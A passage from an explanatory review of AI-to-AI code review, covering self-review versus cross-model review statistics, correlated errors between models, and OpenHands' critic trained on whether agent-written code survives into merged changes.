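Public data don't settle the question either. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 208,145 agent-written pull requests reviewed by the product that wrote them and 45,269 reviewed by a different product. Codex averaged 0.89 comments on its own pull requests and 0.91 on others', while Copilot averaged 2.35 on its own and 1.49 on others'. Nobody knows how many bugs these pull requests contained, so neither pattern shows leniency or strictness. In Zhong and colleagues' data, related code changes followed 30.9% of agents' reviews of agent-written code,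 nearly all of it the reviewer's own, and 24.5% of their reviews of human code. This is the reverse of OpenAI's pattern, but the 30.9% figure comes from only 928 conversations.

Hidden tests allow a more direct check. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 write solutions to 116 programming problems and then review them without running code. The reviewer returned either the original program or a corrected one.

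| Writer | Passed without review | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 | Reviewed by Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 91.4% |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failures and broke 6 programs that had worked, so it could catch many of its own mistakes. A fresh attempt might also have fixed some of those failures, but Xiang and colleagues didn't test this. Opus repaired 26 of the same failures, but it was the stronger programmer, and the programs it reviewed did slightly worse overall than those it wrote itself. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus's work, it repaired 3 programs and broke 13. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the reviewer's ability matters than that using a different model helps.

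A model from a second company may also share some of the first model's errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more closely correlated errors.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose testing for shared blind spots in code review by inserting known bugs into realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers built on the same model, a related model and an independent one. This test would measure missed defects directly, although inserted bugs may be easier to spot than the mistakes a model makes naturally.

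### Training a critic on what developers keep

OpenHands, which develops a coding agent of the same name, used records of daily use to train a critic. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided real conversations into about 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent declared the work finished. Their 4-billion-parameter critic reads the whole segment, including the agent's commands and their output, and predicts whether the agent succeeded. Unlike the critics discussed earlier, it gives scores instead of writing critiques.

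For only 6% of segments, the team knew whether the project had merged the resulting pull request. For 4%, they could calculate code survival, the share of the agent's added or modified lines that remained in the final merged change.

To let the critic learn from the other segments, another language model labeled each one for 24 features, such as insufficient testing, misunderstood intent or a frustrated user. The critic learned to predict these labels along with the outcome. The best version counted a segment as successful only if all of its code survived.

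On new segments from real use, that critic ranked a successful segment above an unsuccessful one 69% of the time. Critics trained only on benchmark attempts did so 45% to 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites this gap as the reason for training on production data.

However, the benchmark-trained critic also failed on a benchmark, doing worse than random choice when it chose among eight attempts at SWE-bench issues. It apparently learned from only about 4,200 attempts, and Shum and colleagues had already found that verifiers trained on so few can choose badly. The amount of data may therefore explain part of the gap.

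On the 148 issues where some attempts succeeded and others failed, the critic trained on real use chose a correct attempt 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for random choice. Across all 500 issues in the benchmark, the gain is about 4.7 percentage points.

The critic was less useful for training. Wang, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model on segments that the critic had scored highly, which raised the share of issues resolved from 46.6% to 47.8%, or six more issues out of 500. Fine-tuning on segments whose code had actually survived worked better, raising the share to 50.4%. Wang, Chen and colleagues still regard survival as a noisy signal rather than proof of correctness, since code can survive because nobody noticed a bug in it.

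OpenHands later added a reviewer for pull requests and a separate agent that tests the changed software. *The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026) describes how the testing agent installs the project, starts servers, opens a browser and tries the new behaviour as a user would. It then posts the commands, output and screenshots, which give developers evidence rather than the opinion they would get from a reviewer that only reads the code. The agent also reports anything it couldn't verify.

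The results come from the developer's use of its own product on one of its repositories. Over six months, the reviewer posted more than 1,000 reviews on over 900 pull requests, and the average time to merge fell by 58%. Other changes in that period, such as better coding agents, could have contributed.

Wang and Smith also report that developers adopted the reviewer's suggestions at a rate approaching that for human reviewers' suggestions. A language model classified each suggestion as adopted or not, and a pull request with no suggestions scored 100%. If the reviewer made no suggestions on 80 of 100 pull requests and developers adopted half of its suggestions on each of the other 20, its average score would be 90%. They give no separate results for the agent that runs the software, so these figures don't show whether running it led to better reviews.
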